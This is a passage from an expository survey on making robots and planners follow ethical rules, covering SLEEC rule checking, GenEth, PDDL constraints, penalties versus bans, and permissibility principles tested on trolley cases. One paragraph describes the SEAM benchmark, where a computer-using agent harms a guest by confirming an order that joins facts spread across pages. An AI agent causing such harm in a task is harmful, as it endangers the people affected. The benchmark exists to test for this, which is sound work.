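This translation depends on where one puts the brackets, which the English sentence does not settle. Troquard and colleagues treat the distress clause as an exception to the "undressed" clause, so distress matters only when the user is undressed, but they note that it could also be an exception to everything before it. For the curtain rule, both readings lead to the same action. If the last clause also required the robot to call a carer, the readings would differ for a dressed user in great distress. The robot would open the curtains on both readings but call a carer only on the second.

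Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, argue for dropping "unless" altogether, because a chain of exceptions can be read in two ways that are not equivalent. Let *p* be "the robot opens the curtains", *q* "the user is undressed" and *r* "the user is highly distressed". Since "p unless q" is equivalent to "p or q", one reading of "p unless q unless r" is p ∨ q ∨ r, where ∨ means "or". It requires the robot to open the curtains only for a user who is both dressed and calm. The other reading is (p ∨ q) ∧ (p ∨ r), which requires it to open them for anyone who is calm, including someone undressed. Assadi and Inverardi's replacement avoids this ambiguity:

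```
IF the user is dressed THEN open
ELSE IF the user is not highly distressed THEN do not open
ELSE open
```

The correction does not change when the robot opens or closes the curtains, because Troquard and colleagues had already fixed the brackets and given each exception its own response. However, the new version omits the robot's explanation, which was the part of the rule that served explainability.

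Assadi and Inverardi's general template can also skip exceptions. It turns "when c₀ then a₀ unless c₁" into "if c₀ then a₀, else if c₁". If c₀ is "the user asks", the robot opens the curtains at every request and never checks the exceptions. Their curtain example works because they changed the first condition to "the user is dressed".

The choice of predicate also matters. Troquard and colleagues run their rule in logic-programming languages which, like PDDL, treat a missing fact as false. They use the predicate "dressed", so if nobody records whether the user is dressed, the program treats them as undressed and protects their privacy. If the predicate were "undressed", the program would treat them as dressed and open the curtains.

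### Checking a set of rules

A rule can be sound on its own and still fail in combination with others. To check for this by computer, researchers write SLEEC rules in a restricted language close to English. Each rule names an event, a response and, if needed, a deadline and defeaters. Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give examples for ALMI, a prototype robot that supports people with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. With plainer names, two of them are:

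```
Fire:  when SmokeAlarm then CallHelp within 2 minutes
Fall:  when PersonOnFloor then CallHelp within 4 minutes
         unless (not assents) then not CallHelp within 4 minutes
```

*Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (Feng, Townsend and colleagues, 2024) presents LEGOS-SLEEC, a tool that checks such rules for four kinds of problem. It translates the rules into logic and searches for a sequence of events that meets certain conditions.

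| Problem | What the tool searches for | The problem exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | A situation in which every way of continuing breaks a rule | It finds one |
| Redundancy | A sequence that breaks one rule and obeys all the others | It finds none |
| Insufficiency | A sequence that obeys every rule and includes a listed harm | It finds one |
| Over-restriction | A sequence that obeys every rule and includes something the robot is meant to do | It finds none |

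The fire and fall rules conflict. Suppose a person falls and refuses help, and a smoke alarm goes off one minute later. The fire rule requires a call by minute three, but the fall rule forbids one until minute four. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which leaves time for a call that satisfies both rules.

Even when there is no fire, that repair makes a person's refusal count for one minute instead of four, a drawback they do not discuss. Their description of how the robot would run gives the fire rule priority over the fall rule, which would remove the conflict without weakening the refusal. A tool can find the contradiction, but choosing between these repairs is an ethical decision.

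Feng and colleagues illustrate redundancy with three rules about curtains. The first requires the robot to open them within 30 minutes of a request, unless the user is underdressed. The second requires it to signal that it will open them, with the same exception, and the third requires it to open them within 20 minutes of the signal. The second and third rules together guarantee what the first requires, so the group can delete the first. If the third rule allowed 40 minutes, the first would no longer be redundant.

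The first of these rules is also an example of insufficiency. Suppose the group lists "the curtains open while the user is undressed" as a harm. If an undressed user asks the robot to open the curtains, it can do so at once without breaking any rule, because the defeater only cancels the duty to open them. This is the missing ban that Troquard and colleagues identified, and a program can find it once somebody has listed the harm.

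The fall rule is too restrictive. An unconscious person cannot assent, so for four minutes the rule forbids the robot to call for help, even though this is when help is most urgent. Calinescu and colleagues limit the ban to people who are responsive. The robot then needs a new ability to detect responsiveness, for example by asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a response. If the developers cannot provide it, they have to rethink the rule or abandon the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancelling such a project as a good outcome.

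Passing all four checks is limited evidence that the rules are right. The tests for insufficiency and over-restriction cover only the harms and purposes that people have listed, and the search for conflicts can miss some kinds of conflict. Two rules can also be consistent with each other and both be wrong.

Still, Feng and colleagues found 62 problems when they applied the checks to nine projects, including a forest-protection drone, a hospital triage system and the dressing robot. The projects had 15 to 39 rules each and 233 in total, so there was about one problem for every four rules. One technical and four non-technical participants wrote the dressing robot's 31 rules, which had 39 defeaters.

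The participants were an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. All were co-authors of the paper, but none had helped to develop the method. No carers or people who would live with such a robot took part, although Townsend and colleagues wanted to include both groups. The study therefore shows that a motivated group of professionals can use the tool, but it is weaker evidence about whether a care home could.

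### How much work it takes

People who want to automate rule-writing often argue that writing rules by hand is laborious and that the resulting rules fit only one context. Calinescu and colleagues agree, calling the translation of general values into requirements for a particular robot "a substantial, application-specific undertaking", though they don't say how many hours it takes or how much it costs.

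Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, come closest to measuring the effort. Eight participants, again from a range of professions, told them that writing rules in the restricted language was "challenging and time-consuming". Part of the trouble was the software, which did not point out typing errors or undefined events, so people had to guess what was wrong. (Kolyakov and colleagues also report 233 rules but only 40 problems, and do not explain the difference from the earlier 62.)

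They then improved the tool and timed four people as they resolved problems it had found. The average time fell from about 3.7 to 2.1 for conflicts and from about 5.0 to 2.4 for insufficient rules. The paper doesn't state the unit, which is presumably minutes. Each person used the old and new versions on different projects, so some of the gain may come from easier problems. They timed only the repair of problems the tool had already diagnosed, not the meetings in which people choose principles, argue about them and draft rules, which probably involve most of the work.

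Defining the terms used in the rules also takes work. Assadi and Inverardi define the single phrase "highly distressed" by age, blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature, using fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth. With three levels each, someone has to decide how distressed a person is in 3⁴ = 81 combinations. (Assadi and Inverardi give 243, which also counts the three possible answers for each combination.) Heart rate and blood pressure also rise for reasons other than distress, so even with every combination decided, the result could be wrong for a user who has just climbed the stairs.

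The claim that rules are context-specific has better support, because one can see it in the rules themselves. Each of these changes would require some of the work to be redone:

- **A different robot.** The revised fall rule is useless on a robot that cannot tell whether a person is responsive. A new sensor can also create concerns that no existing rule covers, so the group has to return to the second stage.
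- **A different home.** One of Townsend and colleagues' rules tells the robot to close the curtains before dressing someone, unless they live on the third floor or above. That exception fails if there is a tower block across the street.
- **A different user or culture.** People differ on what counts as undressed. Assadi and Inverardi let each user score types of clothing and set a threshold. The wording of the curtain rule then stays the same from user to user, but the robot applies it in different cases.

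A new group could start from the existing list of principles, reuse the form of most rules and run the same checks. It should recheck the whole set after any change, since a new defeater can conflict with an unchanged rule. Calinescu and colleagues propose shared collections of rules for each type of application, which seems sensible, but they have no figures on how much work this would save. They also consider it an unsolved problem to adapt to a user whose preferences become known only after the robot is in use.

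### Learning rules from judged cases

People often find it easier to judge a particular case than to state a general rule, and the program in *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) relies on this. Ethicists describe cases and say which of two actions is better in each, and the program looks for a principle that fits all their judgements.

The ethicists first name the features that matter and score each action on them. In one example, a driver keeps drifting out of the lane on an empty road, and the car must decide whether to take control. Taking control scores +1 for staying in lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy, while leaving the driver alone scores −1 and +1. The ethicists judge that the car should take control. GenEth then subtracts the scores of the worse action from those of the better one, which gives +2 for staying in lane and −2 for autonomy.

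In another case, the driver moves into a clear lane to avoid an object, and the ethicists judge that the car should not interfere. The two actions, interfering and not interfering, differ only in autonomy. The difference is 0 for lane-keeping and +2 for autonomy.

GenEth also reverses each case to get an example of a wrong judgement. It begins with a principle that accepts every judgement, right or wrong, and raises the minimum difference required on each feature until it has excluded all the wrong ones. If this also excludes a right one, it adds an alternative clause to cover it. From these two cases, it learns that one action is better than another if either of these conditions holds:

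- lane-keeping difference ≥ 1
- lane-keeping difference ≥ −1 and autonomy difference ≥ −1

If two cases have identical scores but opposite verdicts, the program reports a contradiction. The ethicists then have to find a feature or a difference of degree they left out. This is an advantage over a discussion, where people may not notice the inconsistency.

With four more cases, which add speeding, collisions and danger to people, the principle grows to five clauses. Anderson and Anderson admit that so few cases cannot cover everything, and it is easy to find a gap. Under one clause, better lane-keeping is enough by itself to make an action preferable, and under another, better prevention of harm is enough. Suppose the driver leaves the lane to avoid a pedestrian, and taking control would keep the car in its lane and hit the pedestrian. The principle then ranks each action above the other. Adding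 this case to the training set would fix the fault, but somebody has to think of it first, as with each defeater in a handwritten rule.

To test GenEth, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions about driving, search and rescue, reminding patients to take medication, and challenging patients' treatment decisions. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88 per cent) matched the program's. Most of the ethicists agreed with the program on every question. They disagreed with it most often about challenging a patient's decision.

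The figure somewhat overstates the program's performance. One of the five ethicists also worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 of 112, or about 85 per cent. About 60 per cent of the questions also came from the cases used to train the program, where it was bound to reproduce the verdicts it had been given. On those cases, the other four ethicists' answers show whether they share the project's judgements. Only the remaining 40 per cent of questions test whether the learned principle works on new cases, and the overall figure combines the two.

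### The objection from intuition

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim object that this method relies on ethicists' intuitions. Experiments suggest that morally irrelevant details can sway people's intuitions, and Hooker and Kim argue that professional ethicists do no better. Their evidence about ethicists is indirect, because the review they cite is, as they acknowledge, about whether ethicists live up to their own beliefs.

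Their main example comes from Anderson and Anderson's earlier work. A patient refuses a medicine that would make them slightly more comfortable, and a reminder system has to decide whether to notify an overseer. Notifying scores +1 for beneficence and −2 for autonomy, and staying silent scores −1 and +2. The verdict, which Anderson and Anderson took from two biomedical ethicists, is to stay silent. People use intuition to choose both the scores and the verdict.

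Hooker and Kim also think that scores misrepresent autonomy. They imagine a company that sends an innocent manager to prison to please 10,000 shareholders. If each shareholder's benefit counts as 1, the violation of the manager's autonomy has to count as −10,001 to prevent this. With a single shareholder, −2 would be enough, even though the wrong done to the manager is the same.

This is a good argument against adding up scores, which GenEth does not do. Anderson and Anderson rejected simple weighted sums and set a separate minimum for each duty. A learned clause can therefore rule out a serious violation of autonomy no matter how many people would benefit. Whether it does depends on the cases the ethicists supply, so the objection to relying on their intuitions still applies.

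Anderson and Anderson reply that people who have thought long and hard about ethics acquire expertise. Anderson and Anderson also use only cases on which ethicists agree. Critics can trace each clause back to the cases behind it, so they can find and challenge any intuition they suspect is bad.

Defenders of handwritten rules could point out that deriving rules from a principle requires judgement too. Hooker and Kim propose to derive them from a test of consistency, which requires that an agent's reasons for acting still make sense if everyone with the same reasons acted in the same way. An ambulance driver who uses the siren to get to a meeting on time fails the test, because the city would crack down if every driver did so whenever it was important to be on time. But the action passes if the driver's reason is described more narrowly, as being late for an appointment with the boss in heavy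 traffic. Hooker and Kim require the most general description that is still true to the driver's reasoning, and someone has to decide which description that is.

The two sides also disagree about whether machines should decide cases that divide the experts. Anderson and Anderson think they should not. Hooker and Kim answer that a machine may have to, since not choosing is also a choice. A reminder system that does nothing while ethicists argue has, in effect, decided not to notify anyone. A care home could instead have the system call a nurse in every disputed case, but that would sometimes override the patient's wish for privacy, and the home would have to write this default by hand.

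## How a planner enforces a rule

A consistent set of rules affects a plan only once someone connects it to the planner. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) was an early attempt to do this. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being, which ranks above the law that it must obey orders. The paper gives more ordinary examples. A construction robot told to fill a pothole does so, but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road. A software agent told to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

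### "Dont-disturb" and "restore"

Weld and Etzioni proposed two kinds of condition. The robot must never make a "dont-disturb" condition false, even to achieve its goal, so the planner rejects any order it can carry out only by breaking the condition. The robot may make a "restore" condition false temporarily but should make it true again by the end, unless the goal itself prevents this. For example, a software agent might uncompress a file to print it, then compress it again.

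The bedroom rule would be a dont-disturb condition:

```
dont-disturb( robot not in bedroom  ∨  resident not undressed )
```

Before adding an action to a plan, the planner compares each of its effects with each condition and works out when the effect would violate it. Entering puts the robot in the bedroom, which is a violation if the resident is undressed. The planner then has four possible responses:

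- **Disavow.** If the effect was already true at the start, the planner can add the action anyway. The robot starts in the hall, so this doesn't apply.
- **Confront.** If the action has the harmful effect only in certain circumstances, the planner can prevent those circumstances. Entering always puts the robot in the bedroom, so this doesn't apply either.
- **Evade.** The planner can make sure that the rest of the condition protects it, in this case by having the resident dressed when the robot enters. It adds knocking and waiting, which gives plan B.
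- **Refuse.** Otherwise, the planner drops the action and looks for another way to reach the goal.

The planner arrives at plan B without comparing how much harm each plan does. Weld and Etzioni considered giving it a numerical measure of harm, but a planner that must find the best plan may have to examine every one. Theirs can stop at the first plan that reaches the goal and meets the conditions. Testing a condition is fast because the running time grows with the number of effects multiplied by the length of the condition.

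A dont-disturb condition covers only new violations. If the robot is already beside an undressed resident when it receives the order, it may stay there. Under the formal definition, it may even leave and return, because the condition was false at the start. The definition is lenient so that no set of dont-disturb conditions can be contradictory, since a robot that does nothing satisfies them all.

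Restore would be the wrong form for the bedroom rule. A robot that could leave the bedroom would satisfy the condition by walking in, handing over the tablet and leaving, even though it had already intruded on the resident. Restore suits changes a robot can undo, such as opening a door. The planner first finds a plan for the goal, then adds steps to tidy up, giving up on any tidying it cannot achieve. Weld and Etzioni acknowledge that this can leave an avoidable mess, because the first phase may choose an action with irreversible effects even when a cleaner one is available.

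### Hard constraints

A dont-disturb condition is a hard constraint, which every acceptable plan must meet even if that leaves no plan. The simplest example is the extra precondition on entering. Any classical planner can use it, and it reduces the search because the planner never explores what would follow a forbidden entry.

A precondition restricts one action, but several actions may be able to bring about the same bad state. Gerevini and Long (2006), in *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3*, extended the planning language so that designers can constrain the whole sequence of states a plan passes through. For a home with one resident, the bedroom rule could read:

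```
(:constraints
  (always (not (and (robot-in bedroom)
                    (undressed resident1)))))
```

The PDDL3 operator `always` requires a condition to be true in every state, from the first to the last. Other operators require a condition to be true at some point, or before some other condition becomes true.

The three kinds of hard constraint all give plan B in the original example, but they differ in other situations.

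| Situation | Precondition on entering | `always` | Dont-disturb |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot enters while the resident is dressed, then helps them undress | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| The robot is already in the room with the undressed resident when planning begins | It can hand over the tablet, but cannot leave and re-enter until the resident is dressed | No plan exists | It can hand over the tablet, and can leave and re-enter |

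In the first situation, `always` and dont-disturb both cover the case that the precondition misses. If helping people undress is part of the robot's job, however, both are too strict and would need an exception for permission. In the second situation, `always` does not help because no plan can change the first state, so the robot cannot even plan to leave the room.

Many planners do not support PDDL3 constraints, but a program can often rewrite the problem into one they can solve, which is called compilation. For the `always` rule, assuming the robot starts in the hall, compilation could add "the resident is not undressed" to the preconditions of entering the bedroom, and "the robot is not in the bedroom" to the preconditions of any action that undresses the resident. A designer who adds only the first precondition by hand has not fully enforced the rule, because the resident could still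 be undressed while the robot is in the bedroom.

### Soft goals and penalties

A soft goal is a condition the planner should meet if it can, at a stated penalty if it does not. PDDL3 calls it a preference. To soften the bedroom rule, the designer names the constraint and adds its penalty to the total the planner minimises:

```
(:constraints
  (preference privacy
    (always (not (and (robot-in bedroom)
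                      (undressed resident1))))))
(:metric minimize
  (+ (total-cost) (* 4 (is-violated privacy))))
```

If the penalty is p, walking in (plan A) costs 2 + p and knocking first (plan B) costs 5. An optimal planner therefore chooses plan B if p is greater than 3, plan A if p is less than 3, and either plan if p is exactly 3. The penalty here is 4, so plan A costs 6 and the planner knocks. With a penalty of 2, plan A would cost 4 and the planner would walk in without knocking.

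A planner needs no special machinery for this. *Soft Goals Can Be Compiled Away* (Keyder and Geffner 2014, first published in 2009) shows that any problem with soft goals has an equivalent problem with only hard goals and action costs. The soft goals concern the final state, and a bad condition is penalized by rewarding its opposite. Applied directly to "the robot is in the bedroom and the resident is undressed", this method would impose the penalty only if the condition held at the end of the plan, so a robot that left the room before then would escape it.

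The care robot therefore needs a predicate that records the breach. Let "privacy kept" be true at the start. Entering while the resident is undressed makes it false, and no action makes it true again. The soft goal is for "privacy kept" to be true at the end. Keyder and Geffner's compilation then works as follows:

1. It makes the original actions available only in a "normal mode", in which every plan starts.
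2. It adds a free action, `end`, which switches permanently to an "end mode".
3. It adds two actions that are available only in end mode. `collect` is free and requires "privacy kept" to be true. `forgo` costs p and requires it to be false.
4. It adds a hard goal, "privacy settled", which the planner can achieve only through `collect` or `forgo`.

| Plan | Compiled sequence | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
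| A | enter, hand over, end, forgo | 1 + 1 + 0 + p = 2 + p |
| B | knock and wait, enter, hand over, end, collect | 3 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 |

Without the `end` action, the robot could collect while still in the hall, before anyone had lost any privacy, and then walk in at a total cost of 2. The compilation also prevents the planner from settling the same soft goal twice, because `collect` and `forgo` both use up a fact that no action can restore.

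To prove that the two problems are equivalent, Keyder and Geffner define a plan's utility as the total value of the soft goals it achieves, minus its action costs. The value of a soft goal is the same number as the penalty for missing it. For every plan,

cost of compiled plan = sum of all soft-goal values − utility of original plan

With p = 4, plan A has a utility of 0 − 2 = −2 and plan B has a utility of 4 − 5 = −1. Their compiled costs are 4 + 2 = 6 and 4 + 1 = 5. Because the sum of the values is the same for every plan, the plan with the lowest compiled cost always has the highest utility.

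The compilation also performed well in practice. Keyder and Geffner tested it on 180 problems from the 2008 planning competition's track for optimal planners with soft goals. An ordinary optimal planner solved 78 of the compiled problems, while the track's winner had solved 71 of the original problems. In a second test, with satisficing planners, the ordinary planner LAMA found the best plan, or tied for it, on 97 of 110 compiled problems. The best specialised planner did so on 34.

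A penalty protects the resident only if the planner finds a low-cost plan. Another team had found that compilation made results worse. Keyder and Geffner attribute this partly to that team's heuristic (the estimate that guides a planner's search), which led the planner to forgo every soft goal. If the soft goals had been ethical rules, the planner would have broken all of them. A satisficing planner can return plan A even with a penalty of 1,000, but no valid plan can break a hard constraint.

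The designer could instead add p to the cost of entering while the resident is undressed. The total is the same for a single visit, but differs if the robot has to visit twice and the resident is undressed both times. With p = 4, the soft goal adds 4 to the cost of the whole plan, however often the robot intrudes. Knocking twice would cost 6, so the robot walks in both times. If the penalty applies to each entry, the two intrusions cost 8, so the robot knocks both times. The per-entry penalty is the better encoding here because a second intrusion wrongs the resident again.

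### Ethical features

A reader cannot tell from a penalty of 4 alone what was wrong with the action. *Generating preferred plans with ethical features* (2021), by Martin Jedwabny, Pierre Bisquert and Madalina Croitoru, addresses this with ethical rules, which express preferences among "ethically charged features" and can capture and combine several ethical theories. The paper shows that a planning problem extended with these rules can be compiled into PDDL with soft goals. Zhong and colleagues cite Jedwabny's doctoral thesis, *A preference-based approach to machine ethics for automated planning* (2022), for PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL for writing ethical constructs.

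Zhong and colleagues use PDDL-Ethical in their prototype, Principles2Plan. Each rule has one or more ethical features, which are labels for good or bad characteristics such as dishonesty. For the care robot, a rule might attach the bad feature "intrusion" to entering while the resident is undressed. The user rates the significance of each feature on the prototype's own scale of 1 to 5. A language model writes the rules as PDDL-Ethical code. A program then uses Jedwabny's method to convert the code into ordinary PDDL with action costs, which the standard planner Fast Downward can solve.

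The paper on the prototype does not specify how a significance level becomes a cost, though the conversion can change the plan. If the level itself were the penalty p, the care robot would walk in at levels 1 and 2 and knock at levels 4 and 5. If someone then rewrote the action costs in seconds, so that knocking and waiting cost 180, the robot would walk in even at level 5. A "very significant" rating affects the plan only through the size of its penalty relative to the other costs.

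An earlier framework by the same group shows how a planning model can express different ethical theories. In *Explaining ethical planning using ASP* (Jedwabny, Bisquert and Croitoru, 2020), a self-driving car has to take its passengers to hospital by either a slow side road or a fast highway with a toll gate. At the gate, it can show its real identity and be fined, or lie about its identity to avoid the fine. The framework assigns utilities of 10 to reaching the hospital, 5 to using the highway, −6 to the fine and −2 to the lie.

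| Route | Total utility |
|---|---|
| Side road | 10 |
| Highway, own identity | 10 + 5 − 6 = 9 |
| Highway, false identity | 10 + 5 − 2 = 13 |

A consequentialist theory judges actions by their outcomes, so the framework represents it through these utilities, and the car lies. A deontological theory judges actions by duties and prohibitions, so the framework represents it as a list of norms, such as a ban on any state in which the car has lied. That norm leaves the car only the other two routes, and the side road scores higher.

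The designer could try to get the same result by raising the penalty for lying. Any penalty above 5 makes the side road the best route, but when that road is closed, the car tells the truth only if the penalty is above 6. With a penalty of 5.5, it would lie only when the side road is closed. The ban prevents lying in both cases, and the designer doesn't have to calculate a threshold.

Jedwabny and colleagues recognise that most methods of ethical planning, including their own, reduce to utilities or preferences, which planners already used for other purposes. They suggest that ethical planning differs in its critical need for explanation. Named features should help explain a plan. If the compiled version of plan A ends with an action called `forgo-intrusion`, staff can see, before the robot sets off, which rule it will break.

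### Checking plans from outside

A rule can also stay outside the planner's description, in a separate program that checks the planner's plans and rejects those that break the rule. For the care robot, the planner would generate plan A, the checker would reject it, and the planner would keep generating the next-best plan until it reached plan B.

Hayashi, Taheri and colleagues built a system of this kind for moving and processing personal data, described in *A New Planning Agent Architecture that Efficiently Integrates an Online Planner* (2025). Their non-classical planner breaks a task into smaller tasks using methods people have written, and it can replan if circumstances change. It sends its plans, lowest-cost first, to a legal checker, which rejects any plan that contains an illegal action. An ethical checker then chooses among the legal plans using a ranked list of criteria that starts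 with technical safety.

In one test, the system had to produce recommendations from personal data and send the results to a computer outside the European Union. The owner of one data item had not allowed it to leave the EU, so the legal checker rejected every plan that used it. In another test, an owner withdrew permission after the system had loaded the data. The legal checker rejected the current plan, and the planner switched to different data. A care home could treat a resident's consent in the same way.

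Separate checkers let different people maintain the planner and the rules. Hayashi and colleagues point out that laws differ between countries and that expressing them takes specialist knowledge. Their legal checker is written in Prolog, a logic-programming language that handles exceptions well, and the planner does not depend on how the checker works. But separation requires more communication between the planner and the checkers. In the simplest version of the system, the checkers queried the planner whenever they needed a fact, which took 16,916 exchanges in the most basic test. The number fell to 25 when each checker kept its own copy of the facts relevant to its rules and the planner called it only when those facts changed.

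The larger weakness is that a checker can evaluate only the plans it receives. Hayashi and colleagues limited the planner to 16 plans. Suppose the care home has so many corridors that the planner ranks 16 variants of plan A ahead of plan B. The checker would reject all 16 and never receive plan B, so the robot would report failure although an acceptable plan existed. The ethical checker has a related limitation because it ranks plans without determining whether any is morally right. If it received only plan A, it would choose plan A. Hayashi and colleagues suggest generating a more varied set of plans, or consulting the checkers during planning.

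A checker that runs during planning can reject partial plans. If a plan begins with "enter" while the resident is undressed, the checker can discard it and every continuation, including all the corridor variants that share this step. This is safe for a prohibition because no later action can undo the breach. With a duty such as closing the door afterwards, a later action may still close the door, so the checker has to wait until the plan is complete or show that no continuation could fulfil the duty.

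### A ban or a price

In *Toward Constraint Compliant Goal Formulation and Planning*, Jones and Wray (2024) programmed the same norm in two versions, as a ban and as a cost. Their simulated robot patrols the edge of a warehouse divided into squares and should avoid entering a square occupied by a person. The "deontological" version makes such a move illegal, while the "utilitarian" version allows it at an extra cost.

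In an easy layout, any penalty above 4 made the robot go around people. In a harder layout with a longer detour, the penalty had to be above 8. The robot with the ban went around people in both layouts, which took 30 moves in the harder one. When Jones and Wray considered a limit of 29 moves, this robot had no acceptable plan, so it disturbed nobody only because it did not move. Under the same limit, a robot with a penalty of 9 completed its patrol by going through an occupied square.

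The care robot behaves in the same way. If it cannot knock, a hard constraint leaves it without a plan, whereas under a penalty it still has only plan A, so it walks in without knocking however large the penalty p is.

Even when knocking is possible, a penalty can unintentionally give the least privacy to the residents who need the most help. The robot knocks if p is greater than the extra cost of knocking and waiting, which depends on how long the resident takes to dress. Suppose a second resident has stiff hands and needs twice as long, so that knocking and waiting adds 6 to the cost of plan B, for a total of 8. With p = 4, plan A still costs 6, so the robot walks in on this resident, though it waits for the one who dresses quickly.

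*Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (2021) raises two general objections to including ethics in the quantity a system optimises. The first is that a small change in the numbers can cause a large change in behaviour, as when p moves from 2.9 to 3.1. The second is that measuring the task and the ethics on a single scale requires converting between things that have no common measure. Here, the designer has to decide how many minutes of a robot's time a resident's privacy is worth.

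Defenders of penalties can answer much of this by choosing a very large p. If knocking never adds more than 100 to the cost of a delivery, a penalty of 101 makes an optimal planner knock whenever it can, even when the person inside is slow to dress. Any penalty above 100 has the same effect, so the designer does not have to claim that 101 is the value of privacy. A ban and a penalty would then differ only when every available plan breaks the rule.

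A remaining philosophical objection is that a penalty misrepresents a prohibition. A parking fine can be the same amount as a parking fee, but only the fine implies that the driver did something wrong. A planner treats every penalty as a fee. It adds p to the total and counts plan A as one more acceptable way to deliver a tablet. The penalty doesn't compensate the resident, since it is only a number in the planner's calculation.

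This objection is convincing for the bedroom rule on a routine delivery. The staff would not want the robot to walk in because waiting carried a high penalty or because it could not knock. But the objection does not show that every duty should be a ban, because a ban can also misdescribe a duty. Ross held that most duties can be outweighed, but that an outweighed duty still counts for something. If the designer lifts the ban in emergencies, the rule gives the robot no reason to limit its intrusion during one. With a penalty for each entry, the robot would still favor collecting everything it needs and going in once.

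Jones and Wray revise both robots to find a compromise. When the robot with the ban finds no plan, it is allowed to disturb one person and searches again, so it relaxes the norm only as far as the patrol requires. If the cost is too low to affect the other robot's route and that robot has moves to spare, it plans again with a cost of 5. Relaxing a ban in this way requires the program to distinguish norms from physical obstacles, since the robot can pass a person but cannot pass through a crate. If the ban is a PDDL precondition, the designer has to record that distinction elsewhere.

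The choice between a ban and a penalty should therefore depend on what should happen when keeping the rule is very inconvenient or impossible. A ban suits conduct that inconvenience cannot justify, provided that doing nothing is safe and a person can take over. A penalty suits courtesies, such as avoiding a noisy corridor at night, that a robot can reasonably set aside if the detour is long enough. Jones and Wray add that the difficulty of estimating how bad it is to break a norm may favour a ban. That seems right for most prohibitions, but doing nothing is not a safe default for a robot that might find someone lying on the floor.

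The same distinction applies to duties to help. Delivering the tablet is a hard goal because the home has promised to do it. Also bringing a glass of water could be a soft goal. If fetching the water has an action cost of 2 and the designer values it at 3, an optimal planner includes it. If the kitchen is far away and the action cost is 5, the planner leaves it out, which is reasonable because nobody promised the water.

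A designer can keep a ban from making the robot fail by giving it an acceptable alternative. Suppose the robot can call a carer to bring the tablet, at a cost of 10. If knocking is impossible, a robot with the ban now calls the carer. A robot with a penalty of 4 instead of a ban still walks in, because the total cost is only 6. It would call the carer only if the penalty were greater than 8.

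## Judging a whole plan instead of single actions

A ban or penalty on an action is useful only if the designer can say which action is wrong. Suppose the care robot parks a trolley in a corridor and, an hour later, switches off the corridor light. Neither action seems wrong by itself, because residents can walk round a trolley they can see and an empty corridor can safely be dark. Later that night, a resident trips over the trolley in the dark. A designer who thought of this combination could ban it, but checking each action separately would not catch it.

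Each case in *SEAM* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that operate computers, puts a fact about a person, a fact about an object and the link between them on different pages. For example, one page could list a guest's nut allergy, another a dish's ingredients, and a third an order assigning that dish to that guest. No page is harmful by itself, but the agent does harm when it confirms the final step.

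Checking actions one at a time can also be too strict. To change a bandage, a robot first has to take off the old one, which exposes the wound. A check that rejected every action that made things worse would block this step, and the resident would never get a clean bandage. In *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019) point out that in utilitarian reasoning the best outcome may require a temporary loss, so they define what makes a whole plan permissible.

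### Moral values and the final state

Their model extends classical planning with events that happen at fixed times whatever the robot does, such as the resident's walk to the bathroom. It also gives every action and every fact a moral value, which is negative if it is bad, zero if it is neutral and positive if it is good. An action's value need not match the values of the facts it brings about, so a modeller can mark lying as bad even when nothing bad follows from it.

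The value of a plan's outcome is the sum of the values of all facts true in the final state, so the exposed wound doesn't count against the robot once the new bandage is on. As with soft goals, an intrusion that is over by the end doesn't count unless the model records it. Lindner and colleagues leave this to the modeller, who could add a fact, "privacy breached", that stays true once the robot has intruded.

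### The six principles

In these definitions, a bad fact is one with a negative value.

| Principle | A plan is permissible if and only if |
|---|---|
| Deontological | no action in it has a negative value |
| Utilitarian | no reachable state has a higher total value than its final state |
| Do-no-harm | every bad fact in its final state would still be true at the end, whichever of its actions the robot skipped |
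| Asimovian | for every bad fact in its final state, no alternative plan would avoid that fact |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | no bad fact in its final state is a means to a goal |
| Double effect | it meets the five conditions below |

A fact is a means to a goal if the plan achieves the goal, but deleting that fact from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from achieving it.

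The Asimovian principle is named after Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to cause harm or to allow it through inaction. Every plan that satisfies this principle also satisfies do-no-harm, because skipping actions is one way to make an alternative plan.

Double effect is an older philosophical principle that allows some harmful side effects. In the version for plans, the conditions are:

1. The plan is permissible under the deontological principle.
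2. At least one goal fact is good.
3. No goal fact is bad.
4. The plan is permissible under do-no-instrumental-harm.
5. The total value of the final state is greater than zero.

### Two trolley cases

Lindner and colleagues test the definitions on two well-known thought experiments. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge onto the track, which kills him and saves the five.

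In both models, the goal is for the five to be alive, and the trolley's movement is a timed event. The five are worth +5 alive and −5 dead, and the one man is worth +1 alive and −1 dead. Pulling the lever has a value of 0, and pushing the man −1. Either intervention leads to a final state worth 5 − 1 = 4, while doing nothing leads to one worth 1 − 5 = −4.

| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man | Do nothing, in either case |
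|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Utilitarian | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Do-no-harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Asimovian | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Do-no-instrumental-harm | Permitted | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |

Doing nothing is a plan only in a loose sense, because it fails to reach the goal, but the definitions still apply to it. The Asimovian principle forbids every option, including doing nothing, because each death could be avoided by choosing some other option, although no option avoids them all.

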